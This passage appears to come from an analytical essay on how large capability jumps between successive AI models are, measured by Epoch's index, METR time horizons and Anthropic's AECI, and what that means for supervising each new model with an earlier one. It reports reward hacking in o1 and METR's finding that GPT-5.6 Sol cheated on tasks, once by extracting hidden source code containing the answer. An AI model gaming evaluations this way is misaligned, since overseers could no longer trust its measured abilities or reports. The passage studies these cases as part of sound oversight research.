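The 12.7-point step runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0, June 2024) to o1 (142.7, December). Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so the uncertainty in the step is just the uncertainty in o1's score, which gives a 90% confidence interval of 10.9 to 13.7 points. The size of this step is much more certain than that of most steps between consecutive record holders.

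Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. At that rate, this 12.7-point step would have taken about 25 months (12.7 / 6 = 2.1 years). It took six months, so o1 arrived about 19 months ahead of that trend. Other estimates of the earlier rate give quite different answers.

| Earlier rate, in points a year | Where the rate comes from | Time for 12.7 points | Months early |
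|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Straight line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 months | 45 |
| 6 | Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models | 25 months | 19 |
| 8.3 | Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 18 months | 12 |
| 11 | Upper end of the 90% interval for that estimate | 14 months | 8 |

The first row deserves little weight because it depends on GPT-4's score, which could be several points too high or too low. The estimate of 8.3 comes from an Epoch AI analysis that extends its data back to December 2021, so it includes the rapid rise to GPT-4, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The rate of 6 starts with GPT-4, so it excludes that rise. The higher rate is the better choice if 2023 was an unusually slow period for new records, and even at that rate o1 came about a year early.

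The result also depends on where the calculation starts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about a point below Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, so part of the 12.7 points only brought scores back up to that line. Comparing o1 with the line itself avoids this problem. If the line is extended beyond its last model, it reaches o1's score in April 2026, 16 months after OpenAI released o1.

### How much of the step came from the new training

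Several things changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, including the company that made the model. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a closer comparison because they share a base model. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 (139.7 against 133.1), and the 90% intervals around the two scores don't overlap. At 6 points a year, that gain equals 13 months of progress, yet Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only 18% more computation to train than V3 (4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations against 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>).

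The comparison is imperfect, however. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on outputs from an early version of R1, which it had built on an older base model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit, so the 6.6 points probably understate the full effect. R1's training also combined supervised examples with reinforcement learning. In March 2025, an updated V3 reached 137.1, only 2.6 points behind R1. By then, the two kinds of model were becoming harder to distinguish, and Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

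In the same analysis, Epoch AI expressed the gain as a multiple of training compute. Its analysts fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. They divided this estimate by the compute used to train GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point. On GPQA Diamond, the result is about 9. The new method therefore improved the score about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have, although the reasoning model probably took less than 20% more compute.

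Across other model pairs and two mathematics tests, estimates of the gain range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central value of about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extra thinking, because customers could switch its extended thinking on or off. If the model is essentially the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, as Epoch AI assumes, then the two contributed about equally, or a factor of roughly 3 each for a total factor of 10. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training may come from longer answers.

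Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, but they fit the index reasonably well. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained between 5 and 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, depending on which two models one compares. R1's gain of 6.6 points falls within that range. The evidence suggests that the change of method was worth roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, and that a company with a good base model could make the change in weeks.

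### A one-off rise or a lasting change of pace

A new method could lift capability once and leave the old pace unchanged, or it could make all later progress faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test which of these happened. The first was the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of the 50% time horizon. The other two were indexes built for the study, one combining several mathematics benchmarks and the other using WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

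The analysts fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, *t* is time, *y* is capability, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | Possible one-off rise and change of pace |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Possible change at a date the data choose |
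| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct<sup>2</sup> | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>p</sup>, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be<sup>ct</sup> | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t<sub>0</sub> − t) | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit old data, so the analysts judged each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's forecasts were from the scores of the next six months. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. They also left out observations one at a time to check whether the choice of best curve depended on a single model.

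They also ran every analysis on four versions of the data. One used only record holders, another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third used the best score available on each day. The fourth used straight lines drawn between record holders, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

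On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real change.

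Epoch AI's newer data, from September 2026, allow a rough division of the gain on the ECI into an initial jump and a faster pace of progress. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. The initial jump was therefore about 4.7 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. After that, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year. By June 2026, their line had reached 162, while the line for other models, extended to that date, would have reached about 144. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of this 18-point difference, and the faster pace for more than 13.

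The faster pace therefore mattered more than the jump, at least if the old trend line is a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise. In supervising its models, a developer has to get past a single rise of 4.7 points only once, but the faster pace means more steps, or bigger ones, every year.

It's less clear that the pace changed abruptly in September 2024. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with a 90% interval that ends in August. The method probably produced that early date, because it forced the lines before and after the break to meet. If there was a sudden rise, this constraint places the break too early. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the older line in February 2024.

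The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which are natural targets for this kind of training, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much. In its study of compute gains, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of benchmarks, and little on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, where models guess where a photograph was taken. Most other benchmarks improved by more than five percentage points, so the gains spread beyond mathematics, but unevenly.

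This unevenness is a problem for stepwise supervision. Whether a research plan is sound, or whether a model is hiding something, is much harder to check automatically than the answer to a sum. If reinforcement learning improves models' ability to solve checkable problems faster than it improves their judgment, each new model will be a weaker supervisor than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

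### Was the change sudden inside training?

The published evidence suggests that the step to reasoning models was gradual. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, plots show the model's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with training compute and similarly with compute used at answer time. For o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used about ten times more compute for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at answer time, and still saw clear gains. o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1 on the ECI.

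DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. According to *Reasoning Models*, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% within this single training run. That is most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek could have tested every checkpoint along the way.

But accuracy can still rise quickly in calendar time when the curve on OpenAI's plots is smooth, because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Suppose that accuracy rises by the same amount each time total training compute doubles, and that a hypothetical run uses compute at a constant rate for 32 days. Total compute then doubles ten times between the 45-minute mark and the end. If accuracy starts and finishes where R1-Zero's did, each doubling adds 5.5 percentage points. After one day, the model has made half of its total gain and reached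 43%. The last doubling takes 16 days and adds the same 5.5 points as the first, which takes 45 minutes. A developer who tested one checkpoint a day would see a gain of 28 points on the first day and well under one point a day by the end.

Real runs won't follow this line exactly, and accuracy has to level off before 100%. Even so, a developer who wants evenly sized steps should save checkpoints at equal multiples of training compute instead of at equal time intervals. Average accuracy can also rise smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly.

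### What checkpoints could have offered a supervisor

People outside OpenAI saw the change in two large steps. The first, from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to o1-preview, was 6.7 ECI points, and the second, from o1-preview to o1, was 6.9. But in September, on the day it released o1-preview, OpenAI also published a score of 74.4% on AIME for o1. *Reasoning Models* gives 79.2% for the version of o1 that went on sale in December. On GPQA Diamond, the December version scored slightly lower than the September version of o1. At least on these tests, then, most of the second step had already happened by September, so the three months between the releases are weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI's staff had to deal with it.

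Checkpoints could have divided both steps further. A checkpoint every two points on the index would have split the path from GPT-4o to o1 into about seven stages instead of two. The developer can store the checkpoints during training and check them afterward from weakest to strongest, using each approved checkpoint to help examine the next and leaving the finished model unused until the checks are done. This delays release, and it protects people only if the model can't do serious harm during training.

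Neighbouring checkpoints differ little in capability, but they are likely to share faults because they come from the same run, with the same rewards and largely the same data. In its tests of o1, OpenAI reported cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. If a model learns to do this early in training, an earlier checkpoint may approve of the same behaviour in a later one. A separately trained supervisor could be a better judge even if it were further behind in capability.

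The AIME results suggest that giving the older model more computation can close only part of the gap. With a majority vote among 64 attempts, GPT-4o's score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%, still far below the 44.6% that o1-preview reached with a single attempt. The same method raised o1-preview's score to 56.7%, compared with 74.4% for o1 with a single attempt. On the ARC puzzles, however, GPT-4o's score rose from 5% to 43% when Greenblatt had it write thousands of programs and could test each one on the worked examples. The two tests differ, and solving a problem is not the same as checking someone else's solution, but extra attempts seem to help a weaker model most when there is a reliable way to identify the good ones. A supervisor of open-ended work often has no such method.

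Extra computation also makes it harder to decide what a supervisor has approved. The announced version of o3 went from 75.7% to 87.5% on the ARC puzzles with 172 times the computation and no further training. If staff test a model with little computation and customers or the company later run it with much more, the capability gap has grown without a new model or checkpoint. Testing would have to cover the most computation anyone will use, which for o3 cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

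## How large are the steps when measured by the length of tasks?

Points on a benchmark or an index mean little outside the tests behind them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. The record rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Since early 2025, a new record has typically been about 30% above the previous one, but some companies have more than doubled their own best result with a single release.

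### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some examples. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a programmer a few seconds. Speeding up a program that simulates financial trades takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a four-wheeled robot takes about 30.

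METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

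METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its statistical methods, gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>, which is always shorter than *h*.

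*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.81, with which the curve predicts the following success rates.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

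The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's results can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

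### The record-setting models

METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published the old and new estimates side by side. The table below uses values from that announcement (METR, 2026) and lists successive record holders, except those of 2024, with their 95% confidence intervals. Each multiple compares a model with the one above it that METR tested on the same tasks.

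| Model | Release | Original tasks, minutes | Multiple | Enlarged set, minutes | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 10 | 60 (32–106) | 17 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 1.7 | 121 (74–201) | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 109 (48–235) | 1.2 | – | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 1.3 | 214 (117–480) | 1.8 |
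| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 173 (81–411) | 1.3 | – | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 1.7 | 320 (170–729) | 1.5 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to just under 12, and Opus 4.5's from 320 minutes to 293, the figure Lewis cites. The corrected values therefore belong in a separate table.

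| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon after the correction | 95% interval | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | 4 h 53 min | – | |
| GPT-5.2 | Feb 2026 | about 6 h | – | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 h or more | – | 1.3 or more |

The two tables contain eight steps since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if we use the original tasks up to Opus 4.5 and the corrected values after it. The median step is a little under 0.4 of a doubling, or about a 30% increase in task length. This is close to the increase of about a third estimated from the ECI.

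Steps within one company are larger on this measure too. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times that of Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122 minutes on the original tasks), and Opus 4.6 raised the company's best by another factor of 2.5. OpenAI's step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much smaller, and METR called it an "on-trend improvement".

The choice of tasks can change which step looks bigger. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and Opus 4.5's was 2.1 times GPT-5's. On the enlarged set, the factors were 1.8 and 1.5. The models were the same in both cases, so a difference of this size between two steps is weak evidence about the models.

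The intervals are so wide that those of neighbouring models nearly always overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique on an online forum, points out that even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although it calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable. As on the ECI, the overlap overstates the uncertainty in comparing models, because they all face the same tasks and share part of the error.

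### How fast the horizon doubles

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time is shorter for recent years, and shorter still when measured with the enlarged task set. The estimates below predate the March correction.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
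|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates. A median step equals about five to seven weeks of progress at the two faster rates for the enlarged set.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They used METR's data to estimate how difficulty for AI models rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily below and above that range. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 2 to 30 minutes. They estimate that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

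This matters most for the step to reasoning models, because the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 for o1. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, that tenfold rise overstates the step. Their curve predicts held-out results better than METR's straight line does. But the ECI rose about 5 points per doubling of the horizon between GPT-4 and o1, and only about 3 between o1 and Opus 4.6, which suggests the opposite. The index covers much more than software, which may explain the disagreement.

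### Where the measurement gives out

Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Better performance on short tasks can even lower the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply among the long ones.

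The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few public tasks. Excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%. If Opus 4.5's horizon also changes by that little, the step shrinks from about 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold. METR traced the difference mainly to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that includes one Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the gain is real but shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

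When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Horizons at 80% success are shorter, so the task set can measure them better. METR's note implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, and Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. That would be roughly a threefold step, but it is also uncertain, because fitting other reasonable curves to the data raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

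METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts Sol's cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of Opus 4.6 |
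|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 h | 5–40 h | 0.9 |
| Leaves them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h | 6 |
| As successes | over 270 h | – | over 22 |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Sol scores 6 points above Opus 4.6 on the ECI. If the horizon doubles every five points, Sol's would be a little over twice as long. This conversion is rough, but it makes the highest figure implausible as a measure of honest work.

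METR used automatic searches to find suspicious runs and several human reviewers to check them. A supervising model in a stepwise scheme would have to do the same job. If it missed the cheating, which is behaviour it is supposed to catch, it would also overestimate the new model's ability more than twentyfold.

On 20 November 2026, METR added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing tests and judging arguments are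 both part of a supervisor's work.

### Which objections affect the size of the steps

Several criticisms of METR's method concern the length of the horizons more than the ratio between them. The writer Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, recruited people largely from its own professional network, and paid them by the hour. Hourly pay could encourage them to work slowly, although METR also paid bonuses for speed. If everyone took 30% longer than necessary, all horizons would be 30% too long, but the steps between models, measured as ratios, would stay the same. The steps would change only if the percentage error varied with task length.

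*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this distinction. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

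METR thinks it probably overestimates how long the longest tasks take. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set. Using one method, METR estimates that correcting for errors in task length would reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Such a correction would shrink the latest steps more than the earlier ones.

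The small number of tasks is a more direct problem for measuring individual steps. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original set take between one and four hours, the range where most of the 2025 records fell. A METR author, replying to a critic in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks it could while keeping acceptable error bars. That may be enough tasks to estimate a trend over six years, but not to compare two models released three months apart.

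In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the 99% trend to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. Some commenters on *METR Time Horizons* disagree because the 80% chart seems to them to rise more slowly than the 50% chart after o3. Part of the difference may be noise, because METR found that curves with a single shared slope predict new results better than curves with a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, each step between models multiplies the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor.

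A supervisor needs to be reliable, so suppose staff trust a model only on tasks that it completes at least 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the original tasks, while Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 289 minutes. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about twice GPT-5's, but if GPT-5 supervised Opus 4.5, it would often have to check work more than ten times as long as the tasks it could complete reliably. This comparison overstates the difficulty of supervision because checking work is usually easier than doing it, but by how much depends on the work.

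Marcus also objects that software is only one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined others, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were often less robust. The similar growth rates suggest that steps in other fields may have been roughly similar in size, but they don't establish this for any particular pair of models.

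Witkin's strongest evidence concerns messy tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. One of the original study's authors wrote in a January post for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, though he still believes the core results.

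### Real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies have begun to publish data on the messier work that METR's tasks leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November update by OpenAI (2026) reported how often agents succeeded at tasks on their own.

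The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through those figures, placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range of lengths (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
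| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% horizon barely moved. Success rose on both groups, but proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizon is far shorter than any task in the data, though, so results on short tasks could easily change it.

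The writer Ramez Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google DeepMind, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. His OpenAI figure matches the rough calculation above partly by luck, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He concludes that these extrapolations overstate the 80% horizon on real research work 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

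But those two ratios compare the companies' data with horizons converted from ECI scores, not with measured ones. They imply 80% horizons of about nine and six hours. Compared with the four hours Naam gives for Mythos Preview, the gaps are about 15-fold and 27-fold. The two sources also measure human time differently. METR's contractors start without knowledge of the project, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. This could account for most of the smaller gap, but not all of the larger one.

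Slow growth in the companies' data could also reflect a change in the mix of tasks. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The effect could be large, because success varies so much with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If staff divided their requests equally between the two, the average success rate would be 52%. If they later shifted to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, it would fall to 41% without any change in the agents.

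METR's fixed task set avoids this problem, so it is better for comparing one model with the next. The companies' data are a better guide to what agents can do in actual research, including the work a supervisor would need from them. In those data, agents still have low success rates on some important tasks. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train and evaluate models.

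## Did the models of 2026 break from the trend?

By METR's best estimate, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Records across all companies show a much weaker change, and researchers disagree about what caused Anthropic's speedup. The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Its hacking skill drew most of the attention at first.

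### How Anthropic looks for acceleration

Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI adds internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its points are not equivalent to ECI points. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. Mathematics probably counts for more at the top of ECI.

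Anthropic checks for acceleration by picking a date and dividing the index's slope after it, in points per year, by its slope before it. The result is the factor by which progress sped up. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two such estimates from the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model.

| Where Anthropic placed the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
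|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second ratio is so high because there is little data after the break besides Mythos Preview. The first is based on more data, but it could reflect either a faster pace or a single jump. In the roughly four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the index would rise by 5.7 points at the old rate and 10.6 at the new one, so one extra jump of 5 points would produce nearly the same slope as a lasting change of pace.

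More model releases are needed to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after a 5-point jump, the slope measured from end to end would have fallen to about 20 points a year after twelve months, or 1.3 times the old rate. Anthropic said in the system card that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

### How far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was

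Forecasting AI Futures read the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken just over six months, but it took two. The "over eight months" in the article's title comes from multiplying those two months by the slope ratio of 4.28. Forecasting AI Futures noticed the discrepancy and suggested it might have misread the graph. The results may also differ because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's own score. Todd, using a later version of the graph, also estimates about six months of progress. Six months is the better figure because it depends only on the two models' scores.

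Noise alone probably doesn't explain a step this large. On Epoch's index, the 90% interval for the difference between two recent models is about ±4 points if their errors are independent. If AECI is similarly precise, the step was roughly 4 to 12 points, or three to nine months of progress. Even 4 points is slightly more than the 2.6 that the old trend would have added in two months.

Mythos Preview looks much less unusual on Epoch's scale. Epoch AI had not published a score for it when Todd wrote, but outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to a score of about 161, roughly 6 points above Epoch's score for Opus 4.6. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March, so Mythos Preview would have raised the record by only about 2.5 points, close to the median step. Sixteen days after Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at about 159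 in early April, which would put Mythos Preview six or seven weeks ahead of the trend.

Todd had heard that the score of 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had assigned 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it calibrated its scale. Such an error shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it distorts comparisons with Epoch's scores but doesn't change the ratio between two slopes on AECI.

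A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that the outside estimate of Mythos Preview is Anthropic's own data on a different scale, so the two indexes are not competing measurements. Their results differ because one compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's earlier models and the other compares it with all developers' earlier models. More than half of the 6-point step on Epoch's scale was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's supervisors still faced the whole step if Opus 4.6 was the strongest model they trusted.

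### What could have caused the step

Todd considers four possible explanations: (1) the result is a fluke or reflects a company catching up, (2) Anthropic increased training compute by an unusual amount, (3) models have begun to learn general agentic skills that make further progress easier, or (4) AI has made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He finds the first two most plausible.

Mythos Preview may have exceeded the old trend because it is a larger model. Todd reports that it costs about five times as much, which suggests that it is about five times as large. Training a model five times as large on the same amount of text takes five times the compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained between 5 and 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, so a fivefold increase would add about 3.5 to 8 points. Mythos Preview gained 5.4 more AECI points since Opus 4.6 than the old trend would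 have added, so size alone could account for the excess. This estimate is rough because price is an indirect guide to size and the two indexes use different units.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Anthropic used about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train the model. According to Forecasting AI Futures, that roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute. A training run can therefore be unusually large for one company and still fit the industry's trend.

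Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 falls on the earlier trend line. A general improvement in Anthropic's methods or research speed should have helped both models, so something specific to Mythos Preview, such as its size, better explains the difference. Mythos Preview could still speed up later work, because it may have become available too late to help with Opus 4.7.

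Anthropic gave another explanation in the system card, calling the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It said its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but that this evidence was also the hardest to support publicly because the details were sensitive. Human research and a larger model are compatible explanations, since researchers may have found out how to make a larger model worth training.

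How much AI can speed up progress depends on how far progress depends on researchers rather than on computing power. A simple way to express this is

speed-up of progress = u<sup>e</sup>,

where *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective output, and *e* is between 0 and 1. If *e* is 1, twice the output doubles the pace. If *e* is 0, only other inputs matter.

Forecasting AI Futures reports Greenblatt's estimate that a fourfold gain in output would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Todd converts a 1.6-fold gain into a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Both imply an *e* of about 0.4. Anthropic expected extra output to speed up progress much less. Its staff had estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. That implies an *e* of about 0.19, which means a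 fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

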